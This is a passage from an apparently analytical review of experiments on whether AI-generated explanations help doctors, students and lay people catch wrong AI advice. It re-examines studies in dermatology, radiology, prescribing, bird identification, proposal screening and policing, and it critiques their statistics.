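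More information did not reliably solve the problem. The participants next had access to a dashboard with further explanations and a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. They kept many of their mistaken beliefs, apparently because they could get a good answer to their next question without learning that their last conclusion was unfounded. The researchers then built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, it tells them so and explains why, then offers an explanation that can. In an online test with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both with feature contributions and with the curves. The test measured people's understanding but not whether they would make better decisions.

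### Taking good writing for good reasoning

People may also use the quality of the writing as a shortcut for judging the reasoning. Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person takes in a message. Fluency may be some evidence that a human writer was careful or competent, although a skilled persuader can exploit it. It is much weaker evidence when the writer is a language model, because language models write smoothly whether their answers are right or wrong.

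*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether polished rationales help readers judge forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for readers without technical training. In the first experiment, the models estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7 percent of the time when they saw the data, the contribution of each feature and the forecaster's past accuracy, and 39.2 percent of the time when they also saw a rationale. This difference could easily be due to chance.

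A second experiment replaced some rationales with mismatched text. On a five-point scale, the models' average confidence was 3.81 without any text, 3.95 with the right rationale and 3.90 with the mismatched text. The rise with mismatched text fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the models were almost as confident when the text didn't match the forecast as when it did. In another experiment, the researchers gave the forecaster abnormal data. The rationales then seemed to make the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts, because they made the abnormal data sound reasonable.

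This is weak evidence about people because both readers were language models, the same two that had written the rationales. The mismatched text was also as well written as the real text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fluency from the effect of having any text at all. A better test would show people the same reasons in good prose and in clumsy prose. Fluency probably influences supervisors, but this hasn't been established because no one has run that test on AI explanations.

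### How much is due to the advice?

An explanation nearly always comes with an answer, and the answer alone, even a wrong one, can make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to a language model that got nearly all of these questions wrong. In one of the first two experiments, people without the model declined to answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people who could consult it.

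In the other three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table averages the results of these three experiments.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 27.8% | 1.4% | 33.7% | 5.6% |
| Right | 27.5% | 9.2% | 29.1% | 15.9% |
| Wrong | 44.7% | 89.3% | 37.2% | 78.6% |

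Access to the model doubled the share of wrong answers. People answered more questions but got fewer right, so besides guessing where they would otherwise have said nothing, some must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Their confidence also rose, from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale among unpaid participants in the one experiment that measured it.

Payment helped a little. People consulted the model less often and gave more right answers, but those with access to it still rarely said "I don't know". In the last experiment, advice appeared automatically beside each question and had much the same effect as advice people asked for.

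Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, so these figures don't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. They also didn't compare advice with and without explanations, and some of the advice included a small reason to believe it. For example, one answer said that a pirate ship had a crocodile on its bow and added that this suited the film's Egyptian setting. The researchers think a fluent answer may lower the point at which people feel they know enough to respond, but they didn't test this. People may simply have trusted the AI, or felt that responding was less risky once they had an answer in front of them.

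Adding an explanation to the advice may even reduce the harm. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, those who saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it along with the answer judged the answers more accurately than those who saw the answer alone.

### What subject expertise should change

Subject expertise should help people more in spotting wrong advice than in spotting a misleading explanation. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the model's, but most people asked the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon have no answer of their own to compare. So if doctors accept fewer wrong answers with explanations than lay people do, they may have noticed flaws in the explanations, or they may just have known the right answer. To tell which, researchers must also give both groups advice without explanations.

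Expertise should also make people less swayed by good writing when an explanation makes claims about the subject. A doctor who reads that a fasting glucose of 160 is normal can judge the claim from her training, however well it is written. But that training gives her no way to judge a claim that the AI's output depended mainly on glucose.

The illusion of understanding should also depend on the kind of expertise a person has. A doctor can explain why glucose matters in diabetes, so she is less likely to overestimate how well she understands the disease. But she may still mistake that knowledge for an understanding of how the model uses glucose, and only AI expertise or testing her predictions about the model seems likely to correct that mistake.

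The effect of expertise on whether people accept empty reasons is less clear. Expertise allows people to notice that a reason is empty, but only if they read it attentively, and routine may make them less attentive. In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless questionnaire, with questions such as whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable, to 40 doctors and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. The researchers assumed that the doctors had more experience of formal letters. When the cover letter had what they considered a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, 55 percent of the doctors returned the questionnaire, compared with 32 percent when the form was unusual. Among the people from the directory, 20 percent returned it when the form was familiar and 37 percent when it was unusual.

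The groups were small and the questionnaire had nothing to do with medicine, so this is only weak evidence that experience can make people respond automatically to a familiar kind of message. If so, a radiologist who has read thousands of AI reports may accept an empty reason as readily as a newcomer, at least in cases that look routine.

Expertise should protect people least when they fill in what a true explanation leaves out. It should prevent some errors about the subject. A dietitian wouldn't conclude from a feature list that exercise is pointless. But when the missing information is about the model, an expert has more knowledge to fill the gap with, like the doctor who saw a red edge on a heat map and concluded that the model had judged the mole's outline.

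Doctors should therefore reject rationales that contain false medical claims more often than lay people do, even after researchers account for how each group responds to advice without an explanation. This advantage should shrink or disappear when the explanation is true but invites a wrong conclusion about the model. If doctors resist both kinds of explanation equally well, and resist advice without an explanation just as well, their protection probably comes from having their own answer rather than from an ability to check explanations.

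## Do doctors resist bad explanations better than lay people?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave doctors and lay people AI advice about photographs of skin, with and without explanations. The study provides fairly good evidence that lay people defer to an AI's errors, but much weaker evidence that clinicians catch them, mainly because the physicians were usually wrong before they saw any advice. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and news reports summarised it as showing both.

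### Two tasks and four kinds of help

The first experiment had 623 participants without medical training. They read a tutorial on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. In each participant's set, the AI classified ten moles correctly and two incorrectly, close to its accuracy in tests.

The second had 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience. For each of 12 photographs, they typed as many as three possible diagnoses in order of preference. Ten of the photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a usually harmless rash called pityriasis rosea, and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time because the researchers chose photographs that would give that figure. In tests it had averaged only 48 percent on those four conditions.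 The researchers also recruited 320 medical students to do the same task.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's advice and confidence either alone or with a heat map, three similar cases or a rationale. Some participants judged each photograph on their own and then again with the AI's help, while others had the help from the start and reconsidered their answer after the help disappeared.

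The researchers trained image classifiers to diagnose the photographs, then gave each photograph and diagnosis to a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis. They asked for short bullet points and no refusals, which they acknowledge may have encouraged a confident tone. They did not tell GPT-4V how the classifier had reached its answer or ask whether the answer was right, so it justified wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. Its reasons concerned the skin in the photograph rather than the workings of the classifier, so subject expertise had a good chance to help.

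### Lay people followed rationales in both directions

Lay people judged 69.7 percent of the moles correctly on their own and 75.8 percent with the AI's help. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, on which their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Their accuracy on melanomas, where a mistake can be fatal, rose by half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

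The table shows how each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their unaided judgments.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Rationales helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. But people lost 14.6 points from wrong advice even without an explanation, so the rationale accounts for only the other 6.5 points of the loss. When the AI was right, the rationale added 4.8 points to the gain.

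Given these two differences, people would do equally well with rationales and bare advice if the model were right 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58 percent, of the time. The model was right 83 percent of the time, so people scored 2.9 points higher with rationales than with bare advice. Rationales led to the most right answers overall, even though they also misled people more than any other kind of help.

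The threshold for consulting the AI at all is slightly higher. People who read its advice with rationales would do better than people with no AI only if the model were right more than 61 percent of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)).

These thresholds are rough. Neither the 4.8-point gain nor the 6.5-point loss is statistically significant by itself. Their sum, 11.3 points, is significant (p = 0.032) and measures how much more people's accuracy depended on the AI being right when they read a rationale. The true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 22 points. Xu and colleagues also compared heat maps and similar cases with advice alone, and the result for rationales would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. It's reasonable to believe that rationales made lay people follow the AI more, but a second experiment of this size could easily fail to find the effect.

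The AI models that people consult at home may be less accurate than the classifier in this experiment. In October 2026 the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on images of 200 biopsied skin lesions. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports that each model chose the right diagnosis from six options for 42 percent of the lesions, compared with 62 percent for an image network from 2015 that was retrained on skin photographs. Both newer models mistook a melanoma on a patient's ear for a harmless growth and advised discharging the patient. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 58 percent, because a guess is right half the time with two options but only a sixth of the time with six. The lesions were also hard cases that had worried a doctor enough to order a biopsy.

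### Why the wrong rationales were convincing

One of the photographs showed an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had classified as melanoma. According to the rationale, "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features like this and more often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

The tutorial had taught participants a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry and an uneven border, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to use the same checklist. A participant who checked the rationale would therefore have looked for the right signs and might well have thought she saw them, whereas a dermatologist would know how uneven a harmless mole can be.

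Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people gained about 9 to 12 points more from poor rationales than from poor heat maps or poorly matched similar cases. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's comparisons don't establish this, because they compare poor rationales with other poor explanations, not with good rationales.

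Lay people's confidence rose by about two points out of 100 on average, whether they read rationales or saw only the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, people's confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy if they had read rationales than if they had seen another kind of help.

### Physicians barely changed when the AI was wrong

The physicians' first choice was right for 11.5 percent of the photographs when they worked alone and for about 33 percent with the AI's help. Working alone, they included the right diagnosis among their three choices 16 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent with help. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of their first choice changed by about two percentage points or less, whichever kind of help they saw.

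Bare advice raised their accuracy most, by 25.8 points, followed by heat maps (21.6), similar cases (21.0) and rationales (17.7). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites the same figures for bare advice and rationales from the published paper, and reports that the difference between them is not statistically significant. Rationales could plausibly be anywhere from 21 points worse than bare advice to 4 points better.

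The pattern for physicians is the reverse of the one for lay people. When the AI was right, physicians with rationales gained 10.0 points less than physicians with bare advice, and when it was wrong, they did 2.8 points better. If these differences are real, rationales would beat bare advice for physicians only if the model were right less than 22 percent of the time. But neither difference is significant, so the reversal may be due to chance.

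Rationales may have helped physicians know when to be confident. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without any help, where zero means confidence was no guide to accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians were wary of the rationales and so thought harder. Part of the difference may arise because nearly everyone was wrong without help, which left few right answers for confidence to predict. But that doesn't explain why, when the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with rationales than with the other kinds of help.

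### Seeing the advice first

Whether people had judged first or seen the advice first made no detectable difference to their accuracy in the final round. Those who had judged first were half a point more accurate among lay participants and two points less accurate among physicians.

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of participants who were "deferential", meaning they got a photograph right only when the AI had got it right too. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's advice came first. Among physicians who read rationales, it was 19 points higher, or 12 points after adjusting for differences between participants. Among physicians who saw the advice without rationales, the adjusted share was almost the same in either order.

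This result most challenges the idea that physicians resist bad explanations, and the researchers use it to argue that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu describes "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw rationales first. However, none of these differences between the two orders was statistically significant.

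### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

Suppose a physician misdiagnoses a Lyme disease rash as ringworm, then changes her answer to eczema after the AI wrongly suggests it with a persuasive rationale. She has followed bad advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed because her first answer was also wrong. Physicians were right only 11.5 percent of the time on their own, so most of the bad advice they followed would not have lowered their scores, a problem statisticians call a floor effect.

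A rough calculation shows that the experiment could easily have missed physicians being misled as much as lay people were. When the AI was wrong, lay people shown rationales lost about 30 percent of their initial accuracy. The same proportional loss would have lowered physicians' accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. The before-and-after figures come only from participants who made a judgment before getting help, probably 20 to 25 physicians for each kind of help. Each physician saw two or three wrong answers from the AI, so there were about 60 relevant judgments for each kind of help, and a 3.5-point loss would amount to about two of them.

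The published statistics are just as uncertain. When the AI was wrong, the effect of rationales on physicians, compared with bare advice, could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 15, a range that includes lay people's loss of 6.5 points. Physicians may have been more resistant than lay people, or rationales may have harmed both groups equally.

Scores this low are not unusual when doctors have only a photograph. The Hospitalist reported on an earlier study with many of the same diseases, in which primary care physicians were right 19 percent of the time and dermatologists 38 percent, even with up to four guesses. Lay people do badly on such tasks too. Google Research's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* describes an experiment in which 2,345 people saw photographs and medical details of skin problems. Their accuracy was 7.9 percent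 without AI and 22.8 percent with it, according to Lutton (2026) in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*. Accuracy without AI was already so low that wrong advice could hardly have reduced it, so those lay people might have looked as resistant as the physicians.

The physicians also often didn't follow good advice. If they had always listed the AI's diagnosis first, they would have been right about 80 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. Many seem to have hedged by listing it second or third. A doctor who is reluctant to follow any advice will avoid some of the AI's errors even if she doesn't recognise them.

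### What the medical students can settle

The two groups also had different tasks, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Lay people chose between two answers, so they only had to reject the AI's wrong one, but physicians also had to name the right disease. If each group's initial accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong equaled its overall average, lay people with rationales still recovered the right answer about half the time, and physicians about one time in eight. Lay people did far better by this measure only because their task was easier.

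*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists on diagnosing melanoma, a task closer to the lay one. They averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7 percent when the advice came with explanations. Their accuracy could have fallen a long way but rose slightly. However, these averages combine cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how well the dermatologists resisted the wrong advice.

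Xu and colleagues report that medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 13. Both groups did the same task, so the difference between choosing from two options and naming a disease can't explain this result.

The students' results don't solve the problem of low accuracy, because if the students knew less dermatology than the physicians, their accuracy had even less room to fall when the advice was wrong. The remaining measure, deference, is also flawed because it depends on which photographs people got right, not on whether they changed their minds.

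Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, she has a 78 percent chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting both wrong too. She then counts as deferential, provided that she gets something else right. For a student who also ignores the AI and is right 8 percent of the time (an invented figure), the chance is 85 percent. This gap of about 6 points is nearly as large as the one Xu and colleagues found, although neither person took any advice from the AI.

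The same flaw also affects the paper's conclusion that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Lay people classed as deferential were right 65.8 percent of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 72.5 percent for the others. The conclusion may be true, but some of this gap would appear even if nobody had deferred. To be classed as non-deferential, a person has to get something right that the AI got wrong, and skilled people do that more often.

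Physicians' resilience is also less clearly linked to clinical experience than Columbia DBMI's phrase "scaled directly" suggests. In the preprint's combined analysis of students and physicians, people with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. But people with five to ten years, and those with more than 20, did not differ reliably from the one-to-three-year group. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease were 7 points less likely to be deferential, but this could again reflect more right answers instead of less deference.

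A better measure would be how often people switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis after starting with a different one. The participants who judged first typed their diagnoses before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers should already have the data to calculate this.

### Testing a view or forming one

Xu and colleagues think experts and novices use explanations for different purposes. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and uses the explanation to test it, and her training lets her notice when the reasons are bad. A lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. Xu told Zewe that the same tool can therefore help one user and harm another.

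The researchers also suggest why rationales should affect novices more than other explanations do. Novices have to interpret a heat map or compare similar cases themselves, but a rationale gives them a single, easy story that connects what is in the photograph to a conclusion. It may even change what they see. Someone who has just read about an "irregular border" may look back at a blurred edge and find it irregular.

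This account fits the order result, though that result is weak, because physicians who saw a rationale first had not yet settled on a diagnosis to test it against. It fits the lay results less well. The gain of 13.4 points and the loss of 21.1 come from people who judged each mole before they saw the AI's answer, then gave up their own judgments. Perhaps they lacked the knowledge to defend those judgments, since they had only a short tutorial to weigh against the rationale.

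The account also relies on physicians testing explanations against their own diagnoses, nearly nine in ten of which were wrong. A doctor who tests good advice against a mistaken diagnosis may well reject the advice. This could be why physicians so often failed to put the AI's correct diagnosis first, and perhaps why rationales, which gave them more to disagree with, seemed to help them least. If so, the habit that protects doctors from bad explanations also keeps them from benefiting from good ones, and its value depends on how often their own first diagnosis is right.

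## Do other studies agree that subject expertise protects?

Other studies only partly agree with the dermatology experiments, in which an AI's errors misled lay people but hardly changed physicians' accuracy. People who know a subject well usually give more right answers, with or without an AI. But in two experiments, a convincing explanation for a wrong answer made skilled people more likely to give up the right answer they had started with. Researchers have also counted very different things as expertise, from a medical specialty to a good score on a quiz about six birds.

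### What experts gain from explanations

In one experiment, researchers gave 222 physicians correct advice about chest X-rays. Some were radiologists, who read such images for a living, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. On some images, an annotation marked the abnormality. The annotations raised the non-radiologists' accuracy to about the radiologists' level but made no significant difference to the radiologists.

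The radiologists may have had less to gain. Accuracy was high on most of the six cases in the analysis, and on the hardest one the annotations seemed to help radiologists too. The advice was also labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. Annotations seemed to help less when the advice was labeled as AI, though this could be due to chance. Since all the advice was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether radiologists are better at resisting bad explanations.

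*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists on advice that was sometimes wrong. The 101 radiologists, all in the United States, had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each received 20 real cases with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. The standard format had little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third gave a step-by-step rationale for a single diagnosis.

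Radiologists who read the step-by-step rationales were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard format. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy. In the dermatology experiment, by contrast, physicians seemed to do slightly worse with rationales than with advice alone.

However, asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers. It was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent in the standard format, and the first diagnosis on its list was right in 65 percent. Spitzer and colleagues therefore checked only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0 percent with the step-by-step rationale and 95.8 percent with the list, and the rationale no longer had a significant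 advantage. This check leaves out the cases where the formats differed most. Another analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the rationale. Some of the rationale's benefit probably came from better answers, and it's unclear how much came from better explanations.

More encouragingly, the step-by-step rationale doesn't seem to have made radiologists accept more errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they followed it 30.4 percent of the time with the rationale and 30.6 percent in the standard format. With the list, they followed the wrong first diagnosis 80.0 percent of the time, perhaps because five options look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. But GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step format, and the cases it got wrong weren't the same in every format.

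Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step rationales helped because radiologists could evaluate the reasoning, but one of their results counts against this. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained a mistake, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent when the explanation was right too. If they were checking the reasoning, its mistakes didn't make them less likely to follow the diagnosis. They may instead have compared the diagnosis with their own. That would also fit a report from the University of Michigan that explanations didn't help hospital doctors recover from a biased model's advice.

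Specialist knowledge didn't make the rationales less useful. On cases within their own subspecialty, radiologists were 13.0 points more accurate with a step-by-step rationale than without AI, close to the figure for the whole sample. But everyone in the experiment was a radiologist, so the results don't show how people with less training would have done. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so radiologists would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

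### Giving up a right answer

An explanation has clearly misled someone if it makes them abandon a right answer. The dermatology experiment offered few chances to see this because physicians rarely started with the right diagnosis. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed it more often in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China, who had answered 61.7 percent of a set of practice questions correctly.

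Each student then answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. They divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. One question described a 68-year-old man with abnormal blood fats who had once had a heart attack. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70 percent chance of being right and fenofibrate 30 percent. Half the students saw only percentages like these. The other half also read a rationale, which for this question compared the man's test results with the recommended levels and gave reasons for putting atorvastatin first.

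GPT-4o was right about 73 percent of the time. When it was right, students finished with an average of 93.7 points on the correct drug if they had read a rationale and 87.4 if they had seen only the advice. When it was wrong, the averages were 9.4 with a rationale and 14.3 without. Rationales therefore added 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. With effects of that size, rationales help on average if the advice is right more than 44 percent of the time, so they helped here.

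Two versions of the paper agree that rationales helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The undated version, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It also reports an overall benefit of 3.2 points, but those two figures would produce only 1.9. The December 2025 version's figures are more believable because it includes a second analysis with a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4, which does produce 3.2.

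Some students rated the right drug the most likely at the start, when GPT-4o's answer was wrong. After bare advice, they had an average of only 35.7 points left on that drug, and after a rationale they had 21.3, so the advice alone did much of the damage. When the students were wrong and GPT-4o was right, a rationale raised their final score from 74.6 to 88.4, which is about as much as it lowered the score in the first group. The undated version attributes almost identical figures to students who were unsure of their first answer, but the December version gives a more detailed breakdown and separates students by whether they were right.

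Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a student would have to believe GPT-4o was to change her mind as much as she did. Let p be the share of her points that she first gave to the recommended drug, and q the share she gave it afterwards. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, Bayes' rule gives

implied accuracy = q(1 − p) / [4p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

A student who goes from 30 to 85 points has treated the AI as if it were right 77 percent of the time. (The paper gives about 85 percent for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.) When GPT-4o was right, the average implied accuracy was 83.9 percent with bare advice and 88.2 percent with rationales. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8 and 79.2 percent. Rationales therefore increased the weight students gave to wrong advice almost as much as the weight they gave to right advice.

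### Did the ablest students lose the most?

Khanna and colleagues divided the students at the median in two ways, by how accurate their first answers were and by how confident they were. They call the groups experts and novices, though all were students. The table shows how many points rationales added or removed. The last column shows the average effect with a model that is right 73 percent of the time.

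| Students | AI right | AI wrong | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler and confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| Abler but unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Weaker but confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Weaker and unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

Abler students had more to lose, which may partly explain why these figures seem to show that expertise makes people easier to mislead, at least when they doubt themselves. When GPT-4o was wrong, abler students who were unsure finished with 22.4 points on the right drug after bare advice, compared with 8.6 for weaker students who were confident. The weaker group therefore couldn't have lost 12.4 points, as the abler group did. The losses were much closer as a proportion, at 55 percent for the abler group and 43 percent for the weaker one.

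The difference of about 9 points between stronger and weaker students who were unsure could also be due to chance. There is better evidence that confident, weaker students gained the most when the AI was right. They may have kept their own wrong answers unless the AI's advice came with a reason. If so, persuasive explanations are most useful to people who are confident in a wrong answer.

Beginners don't always benefit from AI explanations, however. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, and correct explanations didn't significantly raise it.

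Khanna and colleagues argue that AI systems should explain their advice only to less able doctors. They estimate that explanations for everyone would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and explanations for the less able half $2.59 billion. Both estimates assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. But 3.3 percent of 500 million is 16.5 million errors, which would cost $181.5 billion, so the published figure of $1.82 billion is too small by a factor of 100.

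A more serious problem with the comparison between the two policies is that the 4.7-point improvement reported for the targeted policy applies only to the half of doctors who would receive explanations. Averaged over all doctors, the improvement is about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 points from giving everyone explanations. More able students also gained from explanations on average, and they would lose that gain under the targeted policy. A second proposal, to show explanations only when the AI is very confident, has the same problem because it would apply to only 52 percent of cases.

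The experiment doesn't support hiding explanations from the most competent doctors. With explanations, the most able quarter of students gained 4.2 points when the AI was right and lost 10.0 when it was wrong, which by the paper's own method gives a small overall improvement of 0.4 points. This differs from the overall loss of 2.0 points reported for these students in an appendix.

### Birdwatchers and matching photographs

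In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) also recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. They recruited 136 people, many through birding and conservation groups, and asked each to identify 12 birds from photographs. They deliberately made half of the AI's answers wrong. As an explanation, some participants read a description of the bird's markings and others saw three similar photographs.

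Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even when that species was wrong. Suppose the AI mistakes a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler. Three photographs of orange-crowned warblers would count as a correct explanation, and would make the mistake look reasonable.

The researchers classed 83 participants as experts based on their test scores. When these experts had named a bird correctly and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 57 percent of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29 percent if they did. Some of this difference arose because mismatched photographs sometimes revealed the correct species, as when all three showed the one the expert had named. Written descriptions had no significant effect of this kind. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show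 how many experts would have changed their answer after advice without one.

Morrison and colleagues also found that experts kept their right answers more often than non-experts did, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. Working alone, the 53 non-experts named only about 7 percent of the birds correctly (46 out of 636). If the AI got half of those 46 wrong, the non-experts had only about two dozen right answers to keep.

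Although the experts were easy to mislead in some cases, they benefited from the AI on average. Their accuracy rose from 48 to 57 percent with descriptions and from 46 to 55 percent with photographs, both higher than the AI's accuracy on its own.

### Judgments without a right answer

Experts can't correct an AI's judgment if nobody knows the right answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied such judgments in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, working with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners judged which of 48 proposals for improving global health equity should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also read a rationale. Some criteria were objective (matters of fact) and others were subjective (matters of personal judgment).

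Rationales made no significant difference to how often screeners followed GPT-4 on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without. The effect was similar for experts and community screeners.

Lane and colleagues defined experts as people with a connection to MIT Solve, who could be employees, reviewers or financial sponsors. A sponsor might know little about health care, while a community screener might be a nurse, so the results don't establish that subject expertise gave no protection. It's also unclear whether following the advice was a mistake, because a rationale can persuade someone by describing a real weakness in a proposal.

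The researchers became more critical of rationales over time. In a conference version with the same title, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) reported that rationales influenced subjective judgments at all levels of expertise, and recommended that people develop skill in working with AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, instead emphasised that rationales increased people's reliance on AI without improving their decisions more than bare advice did. Screeners with AI still did better than those without it. There were also signs that rationales led screeners to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

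The 2025 version reports that screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendations. The 12-point figure is a separate comparison, between rationales and bare advice on subjective criteria only. The more important addition is the finding about quality. If rationales make people follow more recommendations but don't improve the results, the extra ones can't be mostly good.

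Police face a similar problem when choosing where to patrol, since nobody can know for certain which place needs it most. *"Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system"* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this decision, one with 12 retired Dutch police officers and one with 180 online workers who had never worked for the police. In each of eight rounds, participants chose a location, saw a simulated AI's choice and made a final decision. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, while others saw a text explanation, a visual one or both.

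No type of explanation improved participants' ability to tell when to follow the AI. The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the online workers in about three. Officers who saw both text and a visual display reported more trust than the other officers (an average of 61 compared with 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but they didn't make better decisions.

Police experience had little chance to help because of how the study was designed. The researchers assigned the right answers in advance so that the AI was right in four rounds and wrong in four. They also gave both groups the same investigation notes, which told participants how long they had supposedly worked in the area. An officer who relied on his knowledge of real crime could easily have missed the researchers' chosen answer.

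### Who counts as an expert?

The six experiments compared very different people, as the table shows.

| Task | Experts | Comparison group | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading chest X-rays | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians | All |
| Diagnosing from scans | Radiologists | None outside radiology | 65 to 80% |
| Choosing a drug | Students with more accurate first answers | Other students | 73% |
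| Naming birds | People with high scores on a six-bird test | People with low scores | 50% |
| Screening proposals | Staff, reviewers and sponsors | Community screeners | Not known |
| Choosing where to patrol | Retired police officers | Online workers | 50% |

Primary care physicians counted as experts in the dermatology experiments because they were compared with lay people. Similar doctors reading chest X-rays would be in the less expert group. So the findings that experts resisted the AI's errors and that non-experts gained from explanations wouldn't conflict, because both could describe the same doctor.

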